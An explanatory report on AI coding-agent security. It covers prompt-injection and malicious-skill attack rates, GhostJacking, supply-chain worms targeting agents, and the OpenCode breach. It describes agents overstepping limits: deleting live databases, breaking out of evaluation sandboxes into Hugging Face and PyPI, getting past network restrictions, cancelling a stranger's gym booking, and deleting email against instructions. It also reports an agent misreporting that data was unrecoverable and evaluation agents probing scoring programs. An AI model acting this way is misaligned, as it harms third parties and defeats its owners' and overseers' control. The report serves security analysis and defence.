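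### How often an attack succeeds

Several researchers have measured how often a particular attack works once it reaches an agent.

| Attack | Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,826 malicious skill files | Gemini CLI | 95.5–96.1% |
| The same files | Qwen Code | 71.6–74.0% |
| "Agentjacking", a fake report in an error tracker | Agents such as Claude Code and Cursor | 85% |
| "GhostJacking", hostile text in a firewall's log | Claude Code | 90% |

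The skill-file results come from a study by Yang and colleagues, which Vaughan summarises. Tenet, a security firm, reported the Agentjacking figure, and Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) gives the GhostJacking figure. In GhostJacking, a firewall correctly blocks an outsider's malicious request but records its text in the company's own log. When someone later asks an agent to review the blocked traffic, the agent follows the instructions in that text.

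Researchers refine an attack until it works before reporting its success rate, and those who fail rarely publish, so these rates don't measure the chance that an arbitrary prompt injection will succeed. The skill-file attacks also test something slightly different from a hostile bug report, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. A high success rate there mainly means that the agent has little protection once a user installs a malicious skill.

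Even a low rate can be dangerous if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent obeys one hostile instruction in 200, or 0.5 per cent. The chance of at least one success passes 50 per cent at the 139th attempt and reaches about 63 per cent after 200 (1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>). For the same reason, Willison is unimpressed by security products that claim to stop 95 per cent of attacks. With 14 independent attempts, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting past such a filter at least once.

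The calculation depends heavily on whether attempts are independent. An average of 0.5 per cent could mean that every attack works once in 200 tries, or that one attack in 200 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed attack is useless, but trying 200 different ones gives about a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works. AI Now notes that attackers can also learn from failures, using a model's replies to find and remove the elements that look suspicious. On a public repository, an attacker may get many attempts at almost no cost.

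A demonstration cannot show how often such attacks happen in practice. The number of successful attacks depends on how many people attempt them, how many attempts reach an exposed agent, and how often the agent then obeys. The experiments measure only the last of these. An attack that works 0.1 per cent of the time would succeed about 100 times if someone sent it to 100,000 exposed agents, so it could do more harm than an attack that works 90 per cent of the time but that nobody uses.

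Friendly Fire does not give a success rate. AI Now says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but does not say how many attempts it made or how many failed. The lack of known victims in July is only weak reassurance, because Meged's last method of stealing secrets would have left no trace in the logs.

### What defences prevent and what they cost

Wiz recommends that operators of CI agents assume an injection will succeed whenever an attacker controls the input. It advises them to restrict who can supply input and to limit the damage a hijacked agent can do.

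The most direct protection is to restrict whose input an agent receives, as GitHub's automations do by default. But this removes much of the benefit of using an agent to sort public bug reports. Most of those reports come from strangers, and a maintainer has to read each of these before the agent can process it.

**Narrow credentials** limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token or a hijacked agent. The Gemini CLI finding was serious because the token could have led to access to the project's main repository. A token that can only read public code would be nearly useless to a thief. However, an agent with such a token can explain a bug but can't submit the fix, so somebody has to create a more powerful token or copy the change across by hand. Narrow credentials also don't prevent an agent from misusing the rights it still has, such as by putting a malicious change on a branch it may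 edit.

**Network limits** stop an agent from sending secrets to an unknown server or downloading more malicious code, but they also block legitimate downloads. *Codex CLI in GitHub Actions* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex, with its usual sandbox setting in a CI job, cannot fetch packages, so the project has to install them in an earlier step. If the agent finds partway through that it needs another library, it cannot download it. The protection is also incomplete, because stolen data can leave through any permitted destination. One of the Claude Code flaws let an attacker hide information in requests to Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. Data could also leave in the agent's own public reply.

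**Separate environments**, such as disposable virtual machines, keep a malicious program away from the developer's personal files and everything else outside them unless it escapes. But the agent can't use a database or test device that exists only on the developer's machine, and somebody has to maintain a second working copy of the project's setup. Restrictions can also disrupt later steps of a job. By default, OpenAI's CI integration removes administrator rights before Codex starts, and later steps in the same job can't get them back.

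Separating agents would have helped against the Codex flaw, which relied on a folder that two runs shared. Mynavi News relays advice to give each stage its own workspace and treat files from earlier stages as untrusted. Mahammadli's proposal to separate powers goes further. In the stationer's shop, one agent without access to secrets or commands could read the bug reports and label each as "invoice", "delivery" or "other". A second agent, which can edit code, would see only the label. An attacker could then do little more than cause a wrong label. But the second agent would not learn that three notebooks at 3.33 euros produced the wrong total, which it needs to know to fix the bug.

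**Human review** of a finished pull request can keep malicious code out of the product, but it comes too late to stop a theft during the run. Approval before each action can prevent the theft, but someone has to be present throughout the run. The approval prompt must also describe the action accurately, and the person must read it carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. AI Now says people without security training would not recognise the signs of an attack like Friendly Fire. The Hacker News suggests they could learn to notice when an agent runs a program on instructions found only in a documentation file.

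## Reported attacks, accidents and unauthorised actions

An incident report can establish that an attack or accident happened outside the laboratory, and often which safeguard was missing, but not how common such incidents are. The number of public reports depends on how many times people ran agents, how often a run went wrong, and how often somebody disclosed it. Ten reports from ten million runs could mean that one run in a million went wrong and every victim reported it, or that one in 10,000 went wrong and only one victim in a hundred reported it.

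Disclosure also varies with the kind of incident. A company that loses its customers' passwords usually has to warn them, but if its agent deletes internal files, it can restore a backup without telling anyone. The larger number of documented attacks is therefore weak evidence that attacks are more common than accidents.

### Worms in software packages

Most programs depend on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the victims already trust, such as a package. A worm automates this by stealing a developer's credentials and using them to infect that developer's own packages. The first worm seen in npm, Shai-Hulud, appeared in September 2025, according to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain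 attack*.

A variant named Mini Shai-Hulud followed in May 2026. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries, within six minutes. In total, the wave compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million downloads, according to SC Media's summary of a report by the security organisation OWASP. The download figure indicates how popular the packages were rather than how many computers were infected, since most of those downloads may not have been of a malicious version.

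The worm stole credentials and also used coding agents to stay on a machine. VentureBeat reports that it wrote itself into the project settings folders of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code, so that it would run again when a developer next started a session or opened the project folder. The language model has no role in this step, as in the Codex flaw that Check Point reported, so even a model that fully resisted prompt injection would offer no protection.

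OpenAI says in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) that the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company replaced the certificates as a precaution, which forced Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, altered its software or misused the stolen credentials. This is OpenAI's own account, although it hired an outside forensics firm to investigate.

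According to the notice, after an earlier attack on another library, Axios, OpenAI had begun to introduce a setting that refuses package versions below a minimum age. The two devices did not have it yet, and OpenAI says the setting would have prevented the download. *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, similarly recommends waiting at least three hours before downloading a new package. A delay works only if somebody else discovers the malware in the meantime, so users who wait leave that work and its risks to scanners and people who update immediately.

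TeamPCP, the group behind the worm, then published the worm's code. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that on 1 June a descendant of the worm named Miasma compromised at least 32 packages published by the software company Red Hat. The attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and added steps to the company's automated release process. The malicious packages therefore carried valid provenance, a signed record of which pipeline had built them. The record was accurate, but it could not show that an attacker had changed the pipeline. Two days later, another variant infected 57 more packages in under two hours.

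It is unclear who released Miasma. Security teams at Wiz, Microsoft and Unit 42 all say it derives from Mini Shai-Hulud, but warn that anyone could have reused the published code.

Miasma then reached Microsoft's repositories on GitHub. The attackers put the malware directly into source code and set it to run when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations. Microsoft told Expert Insights (*Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, 2026) that it had removed repositories while it checked them for malicious content, had since restored them all, and had notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded the affected code.

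Press reports describe all 73 repositories as compromised, but Microsoft did not say in its statement how many contained the worm. GitHub may have disabled some as a precaution. The number of developers whose machines ran the malware is also unclear, as The Next Web notes.

The likely cause in Microsoft's case is an incomplete clean-up of an earlier attack. On 19 May, attackers published three malicious versions of `durabletask`, a Microsoft package with roughly 417,000 downloads a month, according to OpenSourceMalware. The same project was central to the June takedown. Security researcher Paul McCarty and the company Cloudsmith both suspect that Microsoft never replaced all of the credentials stolen in May, but they infer this only from the repeated target.

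The takedown also caused damage. One of the disabled repositories contained a component that other organisations' CI jobs fetch from GitHub whenever they publish an application to Microsoft's cloud, and those jobs could no longer find it.

On 9 June an unknown person published what they claimed was Miasma's complete source code. Dataminr, a company that sells threat alerts, found payloads for 15 coding agents in it. The payloads show how many agents the worm's makers targeted, but not whether any of the attacks worked.

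### Tampered copies of Claude Code

Other attackers offered developers a fake version of the agent. In October 2025 the security company Safety found an npm package that contained the real Claude Code and three extra files. These files intercepted the user's prompts and login data, according to MyBroadband's *Claude Code trojan found in NPM* (2025). The package had 435 downloads when npm removed it, compared with more than five million a week for the real one.

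On 31 March 2026, Anthropic exposed Claude Code's source code through a packaging mistake. Trend Micro reports that within 24 hours, attackers had set up GitHub repositories that offered the "leaked" code together with malware that steals credentials.

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's own extension marketplace distributed a tampered version of the official Claude Code extension. Downloading Claude Code from its official source, which would have avoided both earlier traps, did not protect developers from this one. Cursor's editor is built on VS Code, but Microsoft restricts its extension store to its own products, so Cursor users have to get their extensions elsewhere.

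The malicious versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, were available for about 11 hours. The extension ran its hidden code as soon as the editor loaded it. Claude Code's permission modes could not stop this code because they govern the agent's actions, and the code ran separately from the agent with the developer's own rights. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the code added the attacker's login key to the computer and tried to open a lasting connection to the attacker's server. It also sent out the user's name, email address and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 stored settings that looked like passwords or keys. The attacker could have used this list to decide which machines to target again.

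According to Cursor's security notice, at most 5,000 users were affected. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* reports this maximum as the approximate number of installations. Cursor says that in most cases the attacker could not have logged in, because turning on remote access requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Macs and Windows machines. The security company Phorion, which analysed the malware, also found a programming error that often kept it from enabling remote access on Macs. Phorion warned that this did not protect Macs that already had remote access enabled.

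Cursor removed the extension, shut down the marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service before reopening it. It found no other altered extensions. Uninstalling the bad version does not stop the malware, which leaves behind separate scripts that keep running. Cursor advised users to isolate the computer and replace every credential it could reach.

Phorion said it had found the package on Open VSX, a public marketplace that many editors use, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security says only Cursor's marketplace was affected. Cursor has not explained how the attackers got in, so the report establishes that the distribution channel failed but not which safeguard should have protected it. Anthropic said its own systems were not breached. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no malicious copies in its extension store or on npm.

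In a very similar attack in May, attackers had tampered with Nx Console, a VS Code extension unrelated to AI. VS Code's automatic updates installed the tampered version on a GitHub employee's device, and the attackers copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

### The OpenCode breach

Background agents need an account with a model provider, and anyone who holds the key to that account can spend the owner's money. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, offers teams a paid service called Console that stores these keys centrally, so team members never see them. This reduces the number of people who could leak a key but puts many customers' keys in one place.

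On 17 October 2026 OpenCode confirmed that an intruder had entered an old system it was shutting down. Keys for outside providers belonging to 1.4 per cent of Console users may have leaked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. The company's chief executive had claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, but that figure covers all of OpenCode, so we can't use it to calculate how many Console users the 1.4 per cent represents. The agent that developers install on their own computers was unaffected, because it does not send their keys to the company.

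Some customers discovered the theft from their bills before OpenCode warned them. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) describes one who reported charges of 281 dollars at OpenAI and 168 dollars at Anthropic, and another who put his losses at 1,700 dollars. OpenAI said it had refunded the credits used in the attack, Anthropic revoked the keys it considered compromised, and Google suspended projects that showed signs of abuse. A spending limit on each key would have capped the losses.

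OpenCode linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack", in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one. Some security specialists doubt this and think it may have been an ordinary theft of keys. The company had not said how the intruder first gained access, so outsiders had little evidence to test either explanation.

During the response, OpenCode's staff asked AI models to analyse the attackers' code, but the models refused because the code triggered their security filters. The staff could continue only after OpenAI admitted them to a programme that gives verified defenders access to less restricted models.

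### Attackers who use coding agents

Attackers can also use coding agents to carry out attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case. Anthropic says it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases.

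Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers chose the tools and the targets, so Claude was doing what its users wanted. They presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

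Anthropic closed the accounts and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Outside researchers criticised the report for leaving out the technical traces that would let others verify its claims. The case is good evidence that a commercial product can assist a real intrusion, but the estimate of how much work the AI did depends on Anthropic's interpretation of its own logs.

### Accidents during ordinary work

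An agent can cause damage without an attacker. In each of the four cases below, an agent used its access to delete something important.

| Agent and date | What it could reach | Harm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent, July 2025 | The live database of an app it was building | Deleted records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies | The user restored the data |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | A live system at Amazon's cloud division | A 13-hour interruption to a cost-tracking service in one region | Amazon restored the service |
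| Claude Code, February 2026 | The servers of an online course platform | Deleted a database with two and a half years of coursework | Amazon's support staff restored it in about a day |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | A hosting account, through a token with very broad rights | Deleted a company's live database and its backups | The hosting company recovered the data |

The Replit case became public through posts by the investor Jason Lemkin, who was testing the product. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but the harness did not enforce this. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the product would keep development databases separate from live ones. With that separation, an agent could make the same mistake on a test copy without harming anybody.

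The Kiro outage became public only in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported it, citing unnamed Amazon employees. According to the newspaper, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon replied in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026) that misconfigured access controls caused the outage, and that a person or any other tool with the same rights could have caused it too. The company has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

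The two accounts are compatible, since the agent chose to delete the environment and its access settings allowed it to. Amazon is right that narrower rights would have prevented the outage, but this doesn't show that an engineer with those rights would have done the same. That would require data on how often people and agents make such choices in similar situations, which a single case can't provide. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the settings.

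Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform, blamed himself in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers based on a written description, and had moved to a new computer without the file that records which servers exist. When he asked Claude Code to clean up duplicates, it used an older copy of that file, which described the live platform, and removed everything listed there. He then added protection against deletion and stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands.

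In the April case, Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, blamed both Cursor and the hosting company, Railway. The agent was working on a test system when it had a problem with its credentials. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Railway later changed its system to delay such deletions.

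Both Lemkin and Crane published messages in which the agent wrote that it had broken its instructions. These messages are poor evidence of what went wrong. A model asked to explain its actions generates a plausible account from the conversation, and that account may not match the process that led to the deletion. The logged commands and the token's permissions are more reliable evidence.

The four cases are also a biased sample. Crane and Lemkin have public audiences, and Grigorev publishes material about software for a living. A small firm like the stationer in the earlier example would probably restore its shop from a backup without writing about it. Deletions that the owner never noticed are missing from the sample.

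### Agents that went beyond their task

The most serious incidents of 2026 occurred while AI companies were testing their own models. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, although the evaluation was supposed to keep them isolated. OpenAI was running the test with reduced safeguards, Infobae reports, so the agents were less restricted than the products it sells.

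Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. According to SC Media, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and gained access to private repositories and credentials. The wider activity also caused an outage in OpenAI's research systems.

METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying more to learn how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers. This resembles the cheating METR had found in GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark runs, but this time the agents also damaged an outside company.

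Anthropic disclosed a similar failure on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one evaluation, Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a nonexistent package, and it published a malicious package on PyPI, where anyone could install it.

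The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A security scanner that was looking for malicious packages installed it and exposed credentials, which the agent then used to enter a security company's systems. PyPI removed the package.

Both companies had asked their agents to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how likely an agent is to break into another company during routine work. They are better evidence about containment, because the barriers that the evaluations depended on failed. The OWASP report that SC Media summarises concludes that prompt instructions cannot reliably contain an agent, and recommends stronger network isolation, narrower credentials and control over what an agent may publish. Companies that run agents in CI rely on the same kinds of barrier, usually with fewer specialists to check them.

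Incident reports lack the total number of runs, which controlled tests can supply. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or about one for every six runs. That ratio depends on the test's tasks, tools and safeguards. It can't be used to estimate the total number of unsanctioned actions by agents in everyday use, because most everyday tasks offer fewer opportunities for such actions and many products have safeguards that a test may leave out.

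The companies responded by halting some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. The Associated Press linked this second pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, instead attributed it to an agent in a training run that got past a network restriction on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It would resume only once it judged that additional safeguards were sufficient.

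## OpenClaw, an open agent that runs all the time

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers, connect to their accounts and control through messaging apps. It can write and run code, but many users mainly want it to handle email, calendars and websites. Its owner decides how much it can access, and no vendor sets limits. Its first year therefore gives some idea of what happens when anyone can run an agent with broad access.

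### From a WhatsApp relay to version 2.0

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. According to Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, it connected a coding agent to WhatsApp. Steinberger renamed it Clawdis in December and Clawdbot in early January 2026. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January. He disliked the sound of that name and changed it to OpenClaw three days later.

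By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub. Some of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January. *Agents Unleashed* reproduces a post titled "Can my human legally fire me for refusing unethical requests?" Such posts are poor evidence of what agents do on their own, because an owner can tell an agent what to write. Journalists also soon found people posing as agents. An exposed Moltbook database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

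On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. OpenClaw moved to the foundation in July, according to TechSpot. OpenAI supports the project financially and technically, SecurityWeek reports, and Steinberger still works on it.

Version 2.0, officially v2026.8.1, came out on 30 August. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that the release involved 933 contributors and more than 16,000 pull requests. According to OpenClaw's announcement, that was about half of all the pull requests the project had ever merged. Before this release, the project had published 106 releases in 230 days, so an owner who wanted every fix had to update about every two days.

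By then the excitement had faded. TechSpot attributes this to commercial products such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork, which had adopted the same idea. People who kept using OpenClaw mostly gave it modest jobs, such as watching an inbox or comparing flights.

### How it works

The central program, the gateway, runs as a background service on the user's machine. It receives messages from apps such as Telegram, Signal or iMessage, checks who sent them and keeps track of each conversation, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains. The model usually runs elsewhere, and the user can connect one from Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, but a smaller one can run locally. The model requests tool calls in the same kind of loop as a coding agent.

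OpenClaw keeps its memory in files that persist between conversations. A file named HEARTBEAT.md holds instructions for regular check-ins, so the agent can start work without a new message from its owner. The check-ins are useful for watching an inbox, but a mistaken or malicious note in memory can affect what the agent does days later.

Users can teach the agent particular tasks by adding skills. Each skill is a folder containing written instructions, in a file named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. Users can write their own skills or install other people's from ClawHub, the project's public collection. This lets people who can't program extend the agent, but they have little chance of spotting a harmful script in a stranger's skill.

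In an example from the project's announcement, your brother messages you to ask which iPad you bought for your father. You tell the agent to find out, and it searches your email for the receipt and sends him the answer. For this simple task, the agent must be able to access private email, read text from other people and send messages. Together, these three abilities let an attacker steal data. Thoughtworks points out that read and write access to an inbox is enough to give an agent all three.

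### Who controls the agent

The main difference from a cloud coding agent is who holds the controls. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent serves as the comparison here.

| | OpenClaw on the owner's machine | Copilot's cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the permissions | The owner, up to full access to the machine | GitHub, with settings the customer can change |
| Who can see the logs | The owner, and the model provider for whatever the gateway sends to it | The customer's team and GitHub |
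| Who can switch it off | The owner | The customer or GitHub, which also sets a time limit |

A model provider can also close an owner's account, as Anthropic did with the spies who used Claude Code. But an OpenClaw owner can switch to another provider, or to a local model that no company can turn off. The foundation can publish a fix for a dangerous fault, but the owner decides whether to install it.

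An agent's owner may be the only person who can switch it off, but may not be able to reach the switch. In early 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI research division, asked an OpenClaw agent to help clean up her inbox. She had told it to "confirm before acting", according to Feig's *Your OpenClaw agents can empty your inbox and leak your data*. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

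A test release in late February added more phrases that stop the agent, such as "please stop" and "do not do that", in several languages. OpenClaw's release notes specify "strict standalone matching", so the phrase has to be the whole message. A message such as "please stop, those are my tax records" would not trigger the automatic stop, and the owner would have to rely on the model to interpret it correctly.

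If an OpenClaw agent harms someone other than its owner, that person may depend on the owner to have kept the logs and to come forward, whereas the vendor of a cloud agent has its own record of what happened.

### Malicious skills

In January 2026 Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party skill and found that, without the user's knowledge, it sent data to an outside server and used prompt injection. They also criticised the lack of vetting in the skill collection. The finding shows that harmful skills could reach users, but the researchers' test of one skill can't show how common they were.

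Counts of malicious skills are minimums, because they include only the ones somebody noticed. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) cites a report of 14 malicious skills that appeared on ClawHub within a month, in a campaign against cryptocurrency users.

Automatic scanning also flags harmless skills by mistake. In a post with figures up to 30 April, Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's website that the team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. A stricter scanner would probably catch more malicious skills but also lead to more appeals.

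Some owners install a skill that tells the agent to behave safely, but a prompt injection can tell the agent to ignore that skill. Help Net Security's *SecureClaw* (2026) describes an add-on from the security company Adversa AI that is meant to avoid this problem. It combines 15 written rules with a plugin whose code checks and tightens the settings. The code works even if the model ignores its instructions, but it covers only the settings it was written for.

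### Exposed installations

The gateway is supposed to accept connections only from the machine it runs on. If an owner opens it to the internet, strangers can find it by scanning, and anyone who gets past its login can use anything the agent has access to. Estimates of how many owners have opened their gateways to the internet vary enormously.

| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
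| 27 January | 679 | Bitsight's observation of distinct installations |
| 30 January | More than 1,800 | An AI-generated summary of press coverage |
| 8 February | 31,674 | Bitsight, as above |
| February | More than 135,000 | A second-hand report of a joint scan |

TechTarget gives both Bitsight figures. The second row comes from OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026), and the last row from a guide by Datawhale. The Bitsight figures are the most useful because the same company made both counts. The number rose 47-fold in the 12 days between them.

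Penligent, a security vendor, warns that reports of "exposed" installations may measure different things. One scan may count every gateway that responds, while another counts only those that anyone can access without a password. Of these sources, only the OECD summary describes the installations as leaking passwords and keys, and it doesn't explain how anyone checked this. There isn't enough evidence here to treat all 135,000 as open to takeover.

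Installations missing from these counts could also be vulnerable. Before version 2026.1.29, OpenClaw's browser interface connected to any gateway address in a link and sent the owner's login token there. A malicious website could collect the token, use it to reach the gateway on the victim's machine, turn off the safety controls and run commands. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the attack worked even on gateways closed to the internet, because the victim's browser made the connection.

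### Controlled tests

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tests six agents of this type, with several models, on 205 cases in 13 categories of attack, including stealing credentials, spreading to other computers and disrupting a business. The tests run the whole agent, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still carry it out through a series of harmless-looking tool calls.

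*ClawTrap* (2026) tests what happens when an attacker controls the network. It intercepts the agent's web traffic and rewrites the replies, so the agent may receive a false page that appears to come from a trustworthy site. Filtering the agent's skills and incoming messages would not prevent this.

These tests cover only particular attacks. The survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the field, because most studies examine one attack or one component and the risks over an agent's whole lifetime remain largely unexplored. This gap is serious for an agent with permanent memory, since an instruction planted on Monday may do nothing until a scheduled job runs on Friday.

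In *Agents of Chaos*, the study that attracted the most attention, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026 and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad command-line access and left out the sandbox, then presented the results as normal. He adds that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, and that anyone else who can talk to an agent shares its access.

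His complaint about the guardrails is fair, and the researchers later acknowledged that setting in the paper. His complaint about the sandbox is weaker, because OpenClaw doesn't use one unless the owner turns it on. The rule of one trusted person is also hard to follow for an agent that reads email. A stranger who sends an email isn't a user of the agent, but the text still reaches the model.

### What version 2.0 changed

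OpenClaw's earlier documentation described the sandbox as optional, with tools otherwise running directly on the owner's machine. Direct execution "remains the default" in version 2.0, according to OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1*, and TechSpot reports the same.

ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), a user's informal test of a later version, 2026.9.3, is consistent with this. The agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder, although it refused one request to create a file there. It used a small local model. A stronger one might have refused more often or found more ways to reach files outside the folder, but either way the owner would have been relying on the model's judgement.

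Other defaults are stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the gateway normally accepts only local connections, and most chat channels send an unknown sender a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. The container version's gateway, however, accepts outside connections unless the owner changes the setting. These defaults limit who can talk to the agent but do little about a hostile email or web page that the agent opens itself. The sandbox would limit the damage in that case.

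The release did improve several controls. An approval now applies to one exact command, and owners can set each session to read-only, guarded, workspace or full access. The agent can use a password in some web requests without exposing it to the model. Code from outside contributors is prepared in a sandbox, which addresses attacks through project files like those on Codex and Claude Code.

The release notes list limits to these improvements. Existing sessions without a permission mode keep their old settings, so upgrading alone doesn't tighten them. OpenClaw still stores secrets unencrypted and relies on the computer's file permissions to protect them. It checks for misleading file links like those Wiz used in its attacks, but an attacker could still swap a link between the check and the edit.

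Version 2.0 also added shared sessions, in which several people can work with one agent. According to the notes, the new roles do not isolate people who distrust each other. Steinberger raised this same condition in objecting to *Agents of Chaos*, and more users are now likely to run into it.

### Actions the owner did not intend

In August 2026 an Australian named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked his OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. Willison identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found a way to book several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class, so he asked the agent whether it could move him to the top.

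The agent found that the booking system let any user cancel anyone's reservation. It tested this on the person who was first on the waitlist and told Andrew he was now third. Andrew had not told it to interfere with another customer's booking, according to eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member*. He asked it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

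Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, compares such agents to a genie that grants a carelessly worded wish. Each description fits part of the case. Andrew set the goal, and his request was loose because nobody can jump a waitlist without displacing other people. But he asked whether it was possible, and the agent chose the method. It could have answered without touching a real person's booking.

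In the dating case of February 2026, the agent had more control over the goal. Jack Luo, a computer science student, had set up his agent to explore its abilities and connect to sites for agents, such as Moltbook. He discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible partners. He had not explicitly asked for this, and said the profile didn't represent him well. Still, an instruction to explore gives an agent permission to choose its own activities. A person given the same instruction might also have tried the site, but would probably have asked before using someone else's name.

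Yue had told the agent to wait for confirmation, so loose instructions can't explain her deleted emails. The agent may have lost that instruction when the harness compacted the conversation, which *Security of OpenClaw Agents* describes as a known threat. A simple software fault can also look like disobedience. After the engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and wrote to random contacts. Boyd blames "half-baked" software in Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

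Outsiders have even less information. In February Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request that an AI agent had evidently written. Willison reports that the agent, apparently running on OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Readers of the exchange could not tell whether the agent's owner had asked for the post, had told the agent to defend its work, or knew nothing about it.

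All of these accounts rely on single runs, and mostly on what the owners chose to tell. To separate the explanations better, researchers could give an agent Andrew's request a hundred times on a copy of the booking site, and add "don't change anyone else's booking" in half of the runs. If the cancellations nearly disappeared in that half, loose wording would be the main cause. If they continued, better instructions would not be enough, and the harness would have to block such actions or ask first.

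### Restrictions, support and safer versions

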